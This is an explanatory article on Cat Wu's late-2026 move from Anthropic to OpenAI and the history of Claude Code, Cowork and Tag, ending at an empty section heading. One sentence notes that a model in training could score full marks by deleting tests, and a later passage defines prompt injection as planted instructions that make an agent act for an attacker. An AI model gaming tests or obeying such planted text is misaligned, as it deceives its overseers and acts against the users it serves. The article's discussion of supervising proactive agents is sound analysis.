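# Cat Wu's move from Anthropic to OpenAI, November 2026

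## Who moved, when and to what job

Catherine (Cat) Wu led product work on Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, until the end of October 2026. At Anthropic she also worked on Cowork, which does office tasks for people who do not program, and on a related product called Tag. She announced on 3 November that she had left, and the next day that she was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, to lead product management for Core Products. That group combines the chatbot ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the interface through which outside developers build on OpenAI's models.

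### Agents, product managers and the two companies

Claude Code, Cowork and Codex are all agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as files, programs and websites. An agent runs in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent's language model receives the task and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next action. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished or the user stops it. A coding agent uses this loop to read, change, run and test a program, and tries again when a test fails.

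Because an agent's actions are real, its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. An agent with access to someone's files can overwrite them, and one with access to an email account can send messages. The companies that build agents therefore have to decide how much an agent may do before it stops to ask. User control here means the user's ability to limit, see, approve, stop and undo what an agent does.

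A product manager decides what a product should do and for whom, and in what order the team should build it. Engineers write the code and usually report to an engineering manager instead. In the fullest account of the move, *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, the Chinese technology site TMTPost says Wu was responsible for Claude Code's product direction and Boris Cherny, the engineer who built the first prototype, for its technical development. The two often gave talks and interviews together. When the American site TechCrunch interviewed Wu in May 2026, it mentioned that people called the pair Anthropic's Batman and Robin.

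Both employers develop large language models and have their headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and released ChatGPT in 2022. It describes itself in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as a research and deployment company, meaning that it develops models and also releases them as products. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models are called Claude.

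Quartz reported that Anthropic had built a dominant position among businesses and developers, largely through Claude Code and Cowork. OpenAI had meanwhile divided its efforts among a video generator, a web browser, hardware and shopping features for ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI had to get productivity right, above all for business customers. By the time Wu moved, the two companies were competing for many of the same buyers. On 5 November TMTPost relayed a statement by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that business customers now brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

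### The dates

Wu joined Anthropic in August 2024, at first as a product manager on the research side. In July 2025 she and Cherny left for Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI programming tool, but both returned to Anthropic about two weeks later. When Wu left again in 2026, Cherny stayed.

| Event | Date in California | Date in Chinese-language reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wu joins Anthropic | August 2024 | August 2024 |
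| Wu leaves for Cursor and returns | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Last working day at Anthropic | Friday 30 October 2026 | 30 October |
| Farewell post | Tuesday 3 November 2026 | 4 November |
| Post announcing the OpenAI job | Wednesday 4 November 2026 | 5 November |

The differences in the last two rows come from time zones, as California was sixteen hours behind Beijing and Hong Kong that week. The earliest time-stamped report of the OpenAI news is Sina Finance's *前Anthropic Claude Code产品负责人吴凯特* (2026), a one-line item in a live news feed from 09:13 on 5 November, Beijing time. Wu must therefore have posted before 17:13 on 4 November, California time.

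Now Finance's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*, a Hong Kong Economic Journal story, dates Wu's farewell post to 4 November and the OpenAI post to 5 November, both in Hong Kong time. When 4 November began in Hong Kong, it was 08:00 on 3 November in California. If the newspaper's dates are correct, the two posts were at most 33 hours apart. Wu had almost certainly accepted the new job before she posted her farewell, although neither post is known to include the date she accepted.

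### What Wu wrote

The farewell post was mostly about how she came to work on Claude Code. In Now Finance's translation, Wu recalled that two years earlier it had been a small internal tool, and that she had asked it to build an environment for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and scoring each attempt; the environment supplies the tasks and the scores. Wu spent dozens of hours steering Claude Code and wrote no code by hand. It worked, she was hooked, and she joined the team.

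She gave no specific reason for leaving and did not criticise Anthropic. According to TMTPost, the same is true of her colleagues Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version of Claude Code, and Thariq Shihipar, an engineer, who had both left the Claude Code team in the preceding two weeks. Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reports that Shihipar announced on 26 November that he too had joined OpenAI.

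Her second post was about OpenAI. The detailed accounts of it are in Chinese, so this is a paraphrase of translations, not her own wording. She began by saying she admired the company for showing the world that scaling works and for bringing AI to more than a billion people. Scaling means improving models by giving them more computing power and more data. Her user figure is consistent with the roughly 1.2 billion that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Core Products at OpenAI, gave in an interview hours after the company's developer conference on 29 September, according to 董's summary for Chinese investors, *重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”，市场还未理解这三大趋势*.

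iFeng's *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026) reports that Wu also credited OpenAI with a lasting belief that good products are central to its mission. A product manager would naturally mention this, and it may also be a courtesy to her new colleagues.

Wu's last point was about the work ahead, and translations of it differ. Sina's *前Claude Code产品负责人宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), which carries a story by the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, says Wu looks forward to building agent products that support users and teams while leaving users in control. TMTPost's version similarly describes agents that help individuals and teams get work done while the user keeps control. The much shorter version from Hong Kong's Now Finance mentions only agents that "escort and protect", a stock Chinese phrase, and omits control. Perhaps Wu used an English idiom about support, and Now Finance kept only that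 half of the sentence.

Two of the three versions include the promise of control, so it was very probably in the original. It is harder to judge how much the promise commits Wu to, because the translations don't include which controls she had in mind. For example, an agent could ask before each risky step, or it could act first and let the user reverse the result. Those are quite different products, but someone could describe either as leaving the user in control.

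### The job at OpenAI

Wu's title is head of product management for Core Products. She reports to Sottiaux, known as Tibo, and works with Nick Turley and Ashley Alexander. TMTPost attributes these details to unnamed foreign media outlets and says OpenAI confirmed them. iFeng gives the same reporting line and colleagues but no clear source, so it may well be repeating the same original report.

These people's jobs date from a reorganisation in May 2026. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an agentic future* reports that Sottiaux, who had been in charge of Codex, took over the central product team. Turley, who had been head of ChatGPT, moved to the division that serves businesses. Alexander, a former vice-president at Instagram who had most recently run OpenAI's health products, took charge of consumer products. Brockman kept overall responsibility for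 product strategy. Wu is therefore one level below the head of the central team and, if Sottiaux reports directly to Brockman, two below the company's president.

Sottiaux, not Wu, leads the group that includes ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface. His portfolio also includes Dots, the always-on assistant agents that OpenAI introduced at its September conference. TMTPost notes that OpenAI has not disclosed which products Wu is responsible for. A head of product management would normally oversee the product managers across a whole group, so her work may touch all of them. What OpenAI has confirmed is also consistent with her having one or two products of her own and a looser role in the rest.

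How her role relates to Turley's and Alexander's is also unclear. Businesses and consumers use many of the same OpenAI products but may want different things from an agent. An employer might want a record of every action and a list of forbidden actions, while a person planning a holiday might prefer fewer interruptions. OpenAI has not said who decides when these preferences conflict.

### What is not public

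The companies have said little publicly. Brockman and Sottiaux both reposted Wu's announcement and welcomed her. Sottiaux added that he looked forward to working with her and joked "CatGPT" in the replies. OpenAI also confirmed her reporting line. Anthropic does not appear to have commented. No large English-language outlet seems to have reported the move in full, although the Chinese press must have got OpenAI's confirmation through some foreign publication.

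Nobody outside the two companies knows who approached whom. iFeng's headline uses a verb that means "to poach", which implies that OpenAI went after Wu. TMTPost, writing an hour later with more detail, says no public information shows whether OpenAI recruited her or how long the two sides had been in contact. The short gap between the posts does not help much, since a quick announcement is just as likely whichever side made the approach.

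Her pay and her shares in OpenAI are also private. Employees of American technology companies usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part when they leave. It is not known how many Anthropic shares Wu held, how many she had earned by 30 October, or whether OpenAI compensated her for any she lost. Even a small holding could be worth a great deal. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and had updated its prospectus on 2 November, the day before her farewell. According to TMTPost, some investors were suggesting a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

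## Claude Code from internal tool to product

Wu was a programmer before she was a product manager. iFeng reports that she studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017 and then spent a year at YouTube. She then joined Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and later Dagster Labs, where she led the work on its first commercial product. From October 2021 to August 2024 she was a partner at Index Ventures, a venture capital firm. She kept programming there and built tools that scanned X for announcements of new companies, according to *Cat Wu*, a profile on the website of the AI Engineer conference, where she spoke.

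Wu joined Anthropic as a product manager for research, connecting the work of the people who train the models with the needs of customers. Claude Code did not exist yet.

### How Claude Code works

Claude Code began as a program for the terminal, a window in which the user types commands. According to *How Claude Code is built* (2025), an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, the program runs on the user's own computer. It exchanges messages with the language model, which runs on remote servers.

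If a user asks Claude Code to fix a login page that crashes when the password is empty, the program sends the request to the model with a list of tools, which are actions the program can carry out. There are tools for reading, searching and editing files, and one for running any command the user could type in the terminal. The model doesn't have any of the user's code yet, so it will probably start by requesting a search of the files for "password". The program runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. In its next reply, the model may request to open one of those files, and later to change three lines and run the tests. If a test fails, the program sends the error message back, and the model can try a different change. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

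Depending on its settings, the program may ask for the user's approval before some of these steps. Anthropic's *Your code’s new collaborator*, a product page from August 2025, lists the searching as a selling point because the user does not have to pick out the relevant files first.

Earlier programming assistants suggested the next few lines while the programmer typed, and the programmer had to check whether they worked. In *Claude Code & the evolution of agentic coding*, Cherny (2025) describes a shift from completion to delegation, in which the user hands over a whole task.

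Wu's reinforcement learning environment is an example of a much longer task. She has not published its contents, but its tasks might be broken programs to repair, scored by the share of tests that pass afterwards. To build such an environment, Claude Code would read an existing one to find the right format, write the new files and run the result. If the run failed because a software library was missing, the error message would name the library, and the agent could install it and try again without help.

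Other faults produce no error message. If a model in training can get full marks by deleting the tests, the environment still runs but rewards the wrong behaviour. In late 2024 a person usually had to notice such a fault and type a correction. Wu has not said how she divided the dozens of hours she spent on the project, but a good part of them probably went on corrections like this.

According to AI Engineer's profile, she also built small web applications to analyse user feedback and ran evaluations to find out which benchmarks Anthropic should trust. The profile puts her total at hundreds of hours of prompting. By the time she joined the Claude Code team, she had used the tool heavily for work she needed to do anyway.

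### From a demo to a public preview

The best source for the early history is "The making of Claude Code", an oral history told by Anthropic employees and early users. Anthropic's *Features* index page dates it to 23 February 2026, a year after the launch. 字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026) retells it at length in Chinese. 字母榜 also wrote TMTPost's article on Wu's departure, so the two articles are not independent. The oral history is a company's account of its own success, but it includes many bugs and wrong guesses that the participants had little reason to invent.

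Anthropic had wanted a coding tool for years. Its co-founder Ben Mann recalled that the company's first product, built in 2022, was a plug-in for the code editor VS Code. Users could chat with it and get a few suggestions, but it could not open files or run anything. Meanwhile, researchers connected models to a command line and taught them to search.

Editing was surprisingly hard. To change one line of a file, the model should specify exactly which lines to delete and add, a list programmers call a diff, rather than rewrite the whole file. Dawn Drain, a researcher who worked on Claude's coding from 2021, joked that she spent an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs.

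This work led to an internal tool called clide. It was slow, and starting it took a string of commands that colleagues compared to a spell, but it could do things no chatbot could. When Drain had a question about a folder too large for one model to read, clide split the folder among a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and collected their answers.

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. He had just written a small code change by hand when his colleague Adam Wolff told him to use clide instead. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the complete change, five to ten lines long, which he had never seen a tool do.

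Cherny worked in Labs, a small group that Mann had started that January because nobody was yet selling a coding agent that could do real work. Cherny's first idea was a modest tool for checking code, and Mann told him to try something bigger. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny says "no one asked me to build this CLI", meaning a command-line program. The two accounts are compatible because Mann wanted some kind of coding agent, and the terminal version came out of Cherny's attempts to learn how outside developers connect to Anthropic's models.

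The first demo, Claude CLI, took about two days to build. When Cherny asked it what music he was listening to, it took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title from the image. He posted a video of it on the company's internal Slack and got two or three likes. By his own account, nobody really understood what it was, including him. The next day at the office, he saw a colleague, Robert Boyce, using it to write code.

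*Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, describes a one-month prototype rather than a two-day one. Presumably the demo was the start of that month.

Wu was one of the most active early users. TMTPost reports that she sent Cherny very long messages about what was wrong or missing, and that he often replied that he had already fixed the bug or built the feature. Eventually he asked her if she wanted to join. None of the accounts gives a date, but he must have asked between the autumn of 2024 and the launch in February 2025.

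Other employees also adopted the tool, despite the quiet reception on Slack. Cherny told Bloomberg (*The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut*, 2026) that chief executive Dario Amodei asked him, "Are you forcing engineers to use this? Why is everyone using it?"

Cherny asked the head of engineering in Labs for more people every week. Wolff, who became the team's first manager, wanted to keep it small because he thought a larger team would overcomplicate the product and spend its time in meetings. Cherny later agreed that the small team had helped. Anthropic approved the project for release in December 2024, and six or seven people then spent a final two-week sprint building features including the login process and the button for reporting problems. Cherny had already added automatic updates, so when a colleague complained, the team could often get a corrected version onto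 that person's computer within minutes.

Anthropic had some doubt about whether to release Claude Code at all. In its history of the product, Foxxe Labs quotes Cherny as saying, "We thought it could be our secret sauce." If the tool made Anthropic's engineers faster than everyone else's, selling it would give that advantage away. The argument for releasing it, which prevailed, was about what kind of company Anthropic is meant to be.

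Wu recalled that many people who tested the product before launch thought the idea was cool but found it full of bugs. The team released it anyway in February 2025 as a research preview, meaning that users should expect an unfinished product. Alex Isken in product marketing came up with the name Claude Code.

Early users disagreed sharply about Claude Code. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, decided within five minutes that it would change everything, and went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it. Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, asked it to add data compression to one of Bun's features. Its first attempts were poor, but it succeeded after several rounds of correction, and he began to rearrange the project to suit the agent. Tristan Hume, who tunes the performance of Anthropic's systems, found it of little use. His work involved specialised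 chips with no public documentation, and early Claude Code was bad at learning about something while investigating it.

Ray was enthusiastic enough to meet Wu and Cherny every week to go through feedback, which became a regular part of Wu's job. But both 字母榜 and *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* date the product's take-off to Claude 4, the model family Anthropic released in May 2025. The better model made the same program far more useful, so it is hard to say how much of Claude Code's success came from product decisions by Wu or anyone else.

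### How Wu and Cherny divided the work

*How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*, a digest of Wu's appearance on Lenny's Podcast, describes Wu and Cherny as dividing their work by time horizon. Cherny set out what Claude Code should look like in three to six months. Wu worked out how to get there from the current version, got other departments to agree and dealt with whatever was holding up a release. The usual description, with Wu in charge of product and Cherny in charge of technology, leaves out much of this. The two thought alike on about 80% of questions.

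A product manager's work is hard to see in the product itself. Cherny built the prototype, and Sid Bidasaria, the second engineer, built subagents, described below. The Pragmatic Engineer calls Wu the founding product manager. iFeng goes further, saying that from 2025 she and her team set the product's roadmap and put together its overall set of features. The mention of her team matters because, by Wu's own description, designers on Claude Code wrote code, engineers made product decisions, and product managers built prototypes. With roles overlapping that much, even the people involved might have trouble saying whose idea a given feature was.

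AI Engineer's profile credits a team with developing auto mode, a later feature that lets the agent work for longer without asking for approval. Conner Phillippi wrote Anthropic's article on auto mode, and Wu appears in its acknowledgements.

Most of what the sources attribute to Wu personally is a way of working. She calls herself a perfectionist and has written that she found it difficult to give up close control over the whole product, so she named the few requirements she would not compromise on and left the rest open to experiment. She also argued against saving money too early. An agent with a tight limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, may fail at a task it could otherwise do, and the team might then drop a good idea. She preferred to find out first whether the task was possible and look for a cheaper way to do it later.

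Wu tested each new model with the same request. In October 2024 she asked Claude Code to add a tool for drawing tables to Excalidraw, an online whiteboard, and it failed. Each later model got further than the last, but Opus 4, in 2025, was the first to succeed even occasionally. By Opus 4.6, in 2026, the team was confident enough to try it live in front of professional developers. One task is a narrow measure, and nobody outside the team scored the attempts. Still, it showed Wu how quickly a plan could become outdated, since a feature that was out of reach when the team started work might be easy by the time it was due to ship.

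### How features reached users

The Claude Code team usually built a rough version of a feature first and gave it to colleagues, whereas a conventional software team writes a specification and gets it approved before building. ZenML's *Building and Scaling an AI Coding Agent Through Rapid Iteration* (2025) reports more than 1,000 internal testers at Anthropic and a weekly cycle of changes. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the team explains that a feature went to outside users only if employees kept using it. According to the digest of Wu's podcast interview, the time needed for a feature fell from six months to one month, and sometimes to a day.

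The to-do list, for example, began as an experiment that no manager had assigned. On a long job, an agent may complete the first few steps and never return to the others, so someone on the team tried having the model write down the steps and tick them off. Colleagues started using it, and the team released it. The model often stopped updating its list partway through, so the program inserted reminders into the conversation at intervals. A later model kept the list up to date without reminders, and the team deleted them.

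The team regularly deleted such workarounds. Mann advised building a product that works perhaps 20% or 30% of the time, expecting the next model to bring it to 80% and the one after that above 90%. If that happens, code that compensates for a model's weaknesses is useful for only a few months and then gets in the way. Mann's approach is risky because the next model may not improve as the team expects. Meanwhile, users have a product that mostly fails, as the first testers of Claude Code did.

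Other features started with users. *Inside Claude Code* (2026), a summary of Cherny's interview with Y Combinator, traces two of them to things people were already doing. Some users kept notes about their project in a text file and told the model to read it. Claude Code now reads such a file automatically at the start of every session if it is named CLAUDE.md. Others asked the model for a plan and told it not to write any code yet. This became plan mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes what to do but changes nothing until the user agrees.

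Wu gave a similar example from web development. People built a website with Claude Code, then copied instructions by hand into Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to test the site. When enough people did this, it was clear that the two products needed a direct connection.

Subagents came from inside the team. A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task, such as searching a large codebase for every use of a function. It has its own conversation and returns only the answer, so the search results do not crowd out other information the main agent needs. Bidasaria built the feature in three days and threw away the first two days' work, which a team that writes code by hand can seldom do. Wolff reported in *Engineering at AI Speed* that by late 2025, Claude Code's developers were producing 90% of their production code with the team's own AI tools. Wolff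 argued that when code is so easy to produce, a team's remaining advantage is how fast it learns, which includes withdrawing features that turn out badly.

Because of this speed, features that users relied on could change from one week to the next, and releasing them as previews left part of the testing to users. The approach also depended on employees being typical users, a fair assumption for a programming tool at a company full of programmers.

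### Two weeks at Cursor

In the summer of 2025, a few months after the launch, Wu and Cherny left for Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. Cherny became its chief architect and head of engineering, and Wu its head of product, both more senior titles than they had held on the Claude Code team. *Anysphere hires Anthropic’s Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (Investing.com, 1 July 2025) reported the news, citing the technology publication The Information.

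Cursor is a program for reading and writing code, which Contrary Research describes as an editor with AI built into every stage of development. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, paid companies such as Anthropic for access to the large models Cursor depended on, and did not at first train its own. Anthropic therefore earned money whenever a Cursor user sent a request to Claude.

Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* estimates that in March 2025 about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from selling other companies access to its models, and that Claude was the default model in Cursor and several similar tools. With Claude Code, Anthropic started selling directly to the programmers who used those tools. Direct sales were worth more because no other company took a share and Anthropic could see how people used the product. Anthropic now competed with Cursor for users, though it still benefited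 as Cursor grew.

Each company also had some power over the other. Anysphere could make another developer's model the default in Cursor. Anthropic could restrict access to Claude, as it did in 2025 to Windsurf, another maker of coding tools. The State of AI says Windsurf got less than five days' notice. So when Anysphere hired Wu and Cherny, it was taking the leaders of a rival product from a supplier it could not easily do without.

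Mascarenhas (2025) reported in *Sources*, published by The Information on 16 July, that Anthropic had rehired both of them two weeks after they left. Mascarenhas relied on unnamed sources and did not say why.

In a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky in February 2026, Cherny said he had gone to Cursor because he liked the product and the team impressed him. Once there, he missed Anthropic's mission, which is to make sure that the arrival of very powerful AI goes safely. This reason reflects well on Anthropic, where he was working when he gave it, but it does explain why he changed his mind so quickly. Neither the 2025 reports nor the later Chinese accounts include an explanation from Wu.

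Any other reason is inference. TMTPost says the pair always seemed to come and go together, which suggests that one followed the other, but it offers no evidence beyond the dates. Sacra's analysis suggests a commercial motive, although it does not apply this to Wu or Cherny. A team inside the company that trains the model can learn early what the next model will do, while at Anysphere Wu and Cherny would have had to build on whatever Anthropic chose to sell. Anthropic may also have made them a better offer, but no terms are public.

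Anysphere has since tried to depend less on its suppliers. The State of AI reports that Anysphere is training its own model on data from programmers who work in Cursor, and that this model will compete with Claude Code. In 2026 a change in Cursor's ownership gave OpenAI a contractual right to stop supplying it, and OpenAI gave notice within two weeks of the deal.

Wu went back to Claude Code, and by the spring of 2026 she was head of product for both Claude Code and Cowork.

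## Cowork and Tag: agents for office work

Cowork came about because people kept using Claude Code for tasks unrelated to programming. Fortune (2026) reported that users with no programming background had used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Technical users also gave it a lot of non-technical work, according to *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, Latent Space's interview with Felix Rieseberg of the Cowork team.

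A coding agent can do this because much office work consists of reading, changing and creating files. Suppose someone has 300 scanned invoices with names like "scan0047" and wants each one renamed by date and supplier. A chatbot can explain how to do it, but a coding agent can read the invoices, then write and run a short program that renames them, without the user ever having to look at the code. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, since it can help with anything a computer can do by running code or terminal commands. He added that the user has to know what they are doing, and few office workers have ever opened a terminal.

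### How Anthropic made Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Mac users on its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), says that the company had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but that they soon used it for almost everything else. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got Cowork on 16 January, business customers on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February. The preview ended on 9 April, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

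Cherny told Fortune that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. In Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026), he says Claude Code built "all" of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* more cautiously says "pretty much" all, and adds that the team had already made some prototypes. So the week and a half was a final sprint, and the team started from a working agent.

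These accounts quote Cherny and Rieseberg but not Wu. The Decoder calls Rieseberg a product manager and Axios describes him as technical staff, so it isn't clear who did the product manager's job on the first version. Wu was in charge of Cowork's product work by May, but no public record shows when she took it over or what she decided before then.

Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code, a loop of model and tools. Claude Code normally runs commands directly on the user's computer, whereas the first version of Cowork ran them in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and could open only the folders the user had chosen. A faulty command could still ruin the files in those folders, but it was much less likely to harm anything else.

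In July Anthropic began moving this work to its own servers so that a task could continue after the user closed their laptop. Since 6 October, new tasks that individual subscribers start on a desktop have also run on Anthropic's servers. When a task needs a local file, Claude gets it through the desktop app, so those servers process the file's contents.

Cowork also looks different from Claude Code. A Cowork user types a request into an ordinary message box, follows its progress through a list of steps and opens a finished document. Claude Code users who approve changes one at a time see each edit to a file before it happens.

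Cowork can now work outside a folder. Connectors link it to services such as email and calendars, and it can use a web browser. Since March it has also had "computer use", in which Claude reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the folder limits don't apply to computer use. If the user has approved an application, Claude can open, change or delete files anywhere that application can.

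### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests using Cowork to turn a folder of receipts into an expense report. In the example below, the prompts follow Anthropic's description, but the details are invented.

An employee photographs forty receipts from a business trip, puts the photos in a folder and connects the folder to Cowork. She asks Claude to delete duplicate photos, make a spreadsheet of the expenses and email it to the accounts department. Claude makes a plan, which she can read and correct. It then reads the date, shop and amount from each photo, and writes and runs a short program that creates an Excel file with formulas for the totals.

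Three of the receipts are in euros, and the employee hasn't mentioned an exchange rate. Claude may stop to ask which rate to use, and she can answer from her phone. It could also pick one without asking, so she should check the rate it used.

Two photos show the same taxi receipt, and she has to click "Allow" on a permission prompt before Claude permanently deletes one of them. This safeguard may be newer than Cowork. The January launch post said Claude would ask before "significant actions", but also warned that it could delete local files if told to.

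Finally, Claude has to send the email. If the email connector has the setting "Needs approval", the result depends on which of three modes she has chosen:

| Mode | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| Manual | She sees a prompt and allows or denies it |
| Auto | It goes out without a prompt unless an automated check flags it as risky |
| Skip | It goes out with no prompt and no check |

She can also set the email tool to "Always ask", an option Anthropic is gradually introducing, and should then get a prompt in every mode. It is less clear whether Skip mode also turns off the deletion prompt. Anthropic's help pages describe that prompt as a general protection, but they also say Claude doesn't pause to ask in Skip mode and list only one exception, for tools set to "Always ask".

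In July, Anthropic announced the mobile version in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* and promised that nothing would ship until the user had reviewed and approved it. This fairly describes the email step in Manual mode, but in Auto mode the report could reach the accounts department before the employee has opened it.

### Tag

Anthropic launched Tag, which is designed for teams, on 23 June 2026 as a beta for business customers inside the workplace messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that anyone in a channel, a group conversation, can write "@Claude" and a request. Claude works through the task in stages and replies in the same conversation. The whole channel shares one Claude, so everyone can see what it is doing and a colleague can take over where someone else stopped.

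Wu described a typical case to Willison in July. She would ask Tag for a first version of a new Cowork feature and a recording of it working, then bring in a designer. The designer would ask Tag for changes and pass the work to an engineer to finish.

People outside engineering use Tag to learn about product features. Shihipar said that Anthropic's marketing staff ask Tag about a feature, and it reads the code, explains the feature and records itself using it. In a collection of examples from Anthropic, a sales representative needs a non-technical explanation of a new feature for customers, and Tag turns a Slack discussion into a finished document.

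Administrators decide which tools and information Tag can use in each channel. Its memory follows the same boundaries, so a Claude set up for the sales team does not share what it has learned with engineers. Administrators can also limit spending and read a log of everything Claude has done and who asked for it.

Anthropic said at the launch that its internal version of Tag created 65% of its product team's code. Wu gave the same percentage for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. These are different measures, since one pull request might change a single line and another several thousand. Both figures cover software work at Anthropic, so they don't measure how well Tag does office work elsewhere.

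Wu often spoke for Tag in public, though her title still covered only Claude Code and Cowork. She told Reuters that many of Tag's capabilities already existed, and that it was powerful because people could tag it like a coworker, according to Quartz's report on the launch (2026). In July she listed Tag with Claude Code and Cowork when she described how her product managers kept track of launches, and she thanked the Tag team when she left. She therefore probably had some responsibility for Tag, but no public source defines her role.

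### Agents that act without a request

Wu discussed the future of agents in an interview with TechCrunch at Anthropic's developer conference, which InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) dates to 6 May. NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them* reports that she called the next step "proactivity". People already used AI to automate repetitive work such as drafting replies. She expected that Claude would next learn what a person works on and set up some of these automations itself.

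Cowork users have been able to schedule tasks since February, but they have to write the instructions. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, includes a sample instruction for a marketing presentation every Monday. It specifies where to find the numbers, what belongs on each slide, where to save the file, and that Claude should flag anything that moved by more than 10%. In Wu's version, Claude would notice that someone makes this presentation every week and arrange to do it for them, which would be most useful to people who would never have thought to ask.

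Tag already does some of this. A team can turn on "ambient" behaviour, which lets Claude post information it judges useful and follow up on discussions that have gone quiet. Wu also described giving Tag a single instruction to watch a channel for bug reports, after which it writes a fix for each new report and alerts the engineer who last worked on that part of the code.

One objection is that such an agent is harder to supervise. Someone who writes the instructions for a Monday presentation knows what to expect and when. If Claude sets up the task, the user first has to work out what the task was meant to do, and may not even know that it ran.

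Anthropic's safety advice gives some support to this worry, even for tasks that users schedule themselves. Anthropic warns users that they cannot watch these tasks in real time, and advises them to start with low-risk work and not to schedule purchases or messages. A proactive agent may also read more text from strangers, some of which could be a prompt injection, an instruction planted to make the agent act for an attacker. Shihipar gave the example of a company's bot that reads every message in a Slack channel collecting feedback from the public.

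Wu does not seem to have answered the objection directly, but in May she said people would still need expert knowledge to supervise agents and to understand when they make mistakes. That is sensible, but it is a hard requirement for someone who hands over a task because they don't know how to do it.

In July she told Willison that her team was moving towards a world where "humans don't need to be in the loop" for code review, the checking of changes before they go into a product. At first a person reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team stopped using human review for the parts of the code where the automated reviewer was catching every problem. If a bad change caused an incident, they added it to the tests for future versions of the reviewer. People continued to check the most critical changes.

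This is a good answer for software, where a serious mistake often causes a visible failure that engineers can trace to a particular change. Office work has fewer signals like that. A presentation with the wrong sales figure still opens normally, and nobody may notice the error for months. An automated reviewer also has more trouble judging whether the user wanted the work at all, especially when there was no request to compare it with.

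People can at least use Tag's log to find out afterwards what happened. Companies can also give Tag its own login instead of an employee's, which Shihipar said makes its actions easier to audit.

On 21 October, nine days before Wu's last working day, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. OpenAI had introduced its Dots assistants three weeks earlier. There is no record of whether Wu worked on Duet.

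### Cowork becomes part of Claude

Anthropic merged Cowork with its ordinary chatbot in stages. In July the two began to share a home screen. In August Anthropic joined their memories, so that Cowork could use what a user had told Claude in a chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that the shared memory did not include Claude Code.

The full merger began on 16 September with the Pro and Max plans. Until then, users had chosen "Chat" or "Cowork" before typing a request. Now the model decides whether to answer or start a longer task. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) described this as part of a push to build a "superapp", a single app for many purposes. OpenAI was combining ChatGPT and Codex in the same period. No public account describes Wu's part in Anthropic's decision.

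The merger makes the permission settings matter to more people, since someone who only meant to chat may now start an agent. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* assured users that they would keep the final say. On 25 September, Vonk (2026) wrote in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* that Manual was the default in the new version. Anthropic's help page now says that Auto is becoming the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Manual remains the default for most Enterprise use. People who last chose Manual keep it, but everyone else on those four plans must switch to it to approve the agent's actions themselves.

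Anthropic has published little about how many people use Cowork, but in July it said that more than 90% of Cowork's use was not software development, and that business operations and content creation together made up roughly half. These percentages show that people use Cowork for the kind of work it was meant for.

The other evidence comes from customers Anthropic chose to feature. Anthropic's *Office Hours with Boris Cherny* reports that the delivery company DoorDash gave all 4,000 of its employees access to Cowork, though not all of them necessarily use it. In Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, software engineer Nick Benyo says colleagues across his organisation build their own dashboards in minutes, a job that used to need an engineer or specialist software.

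## How much Claude Code asks before it acts

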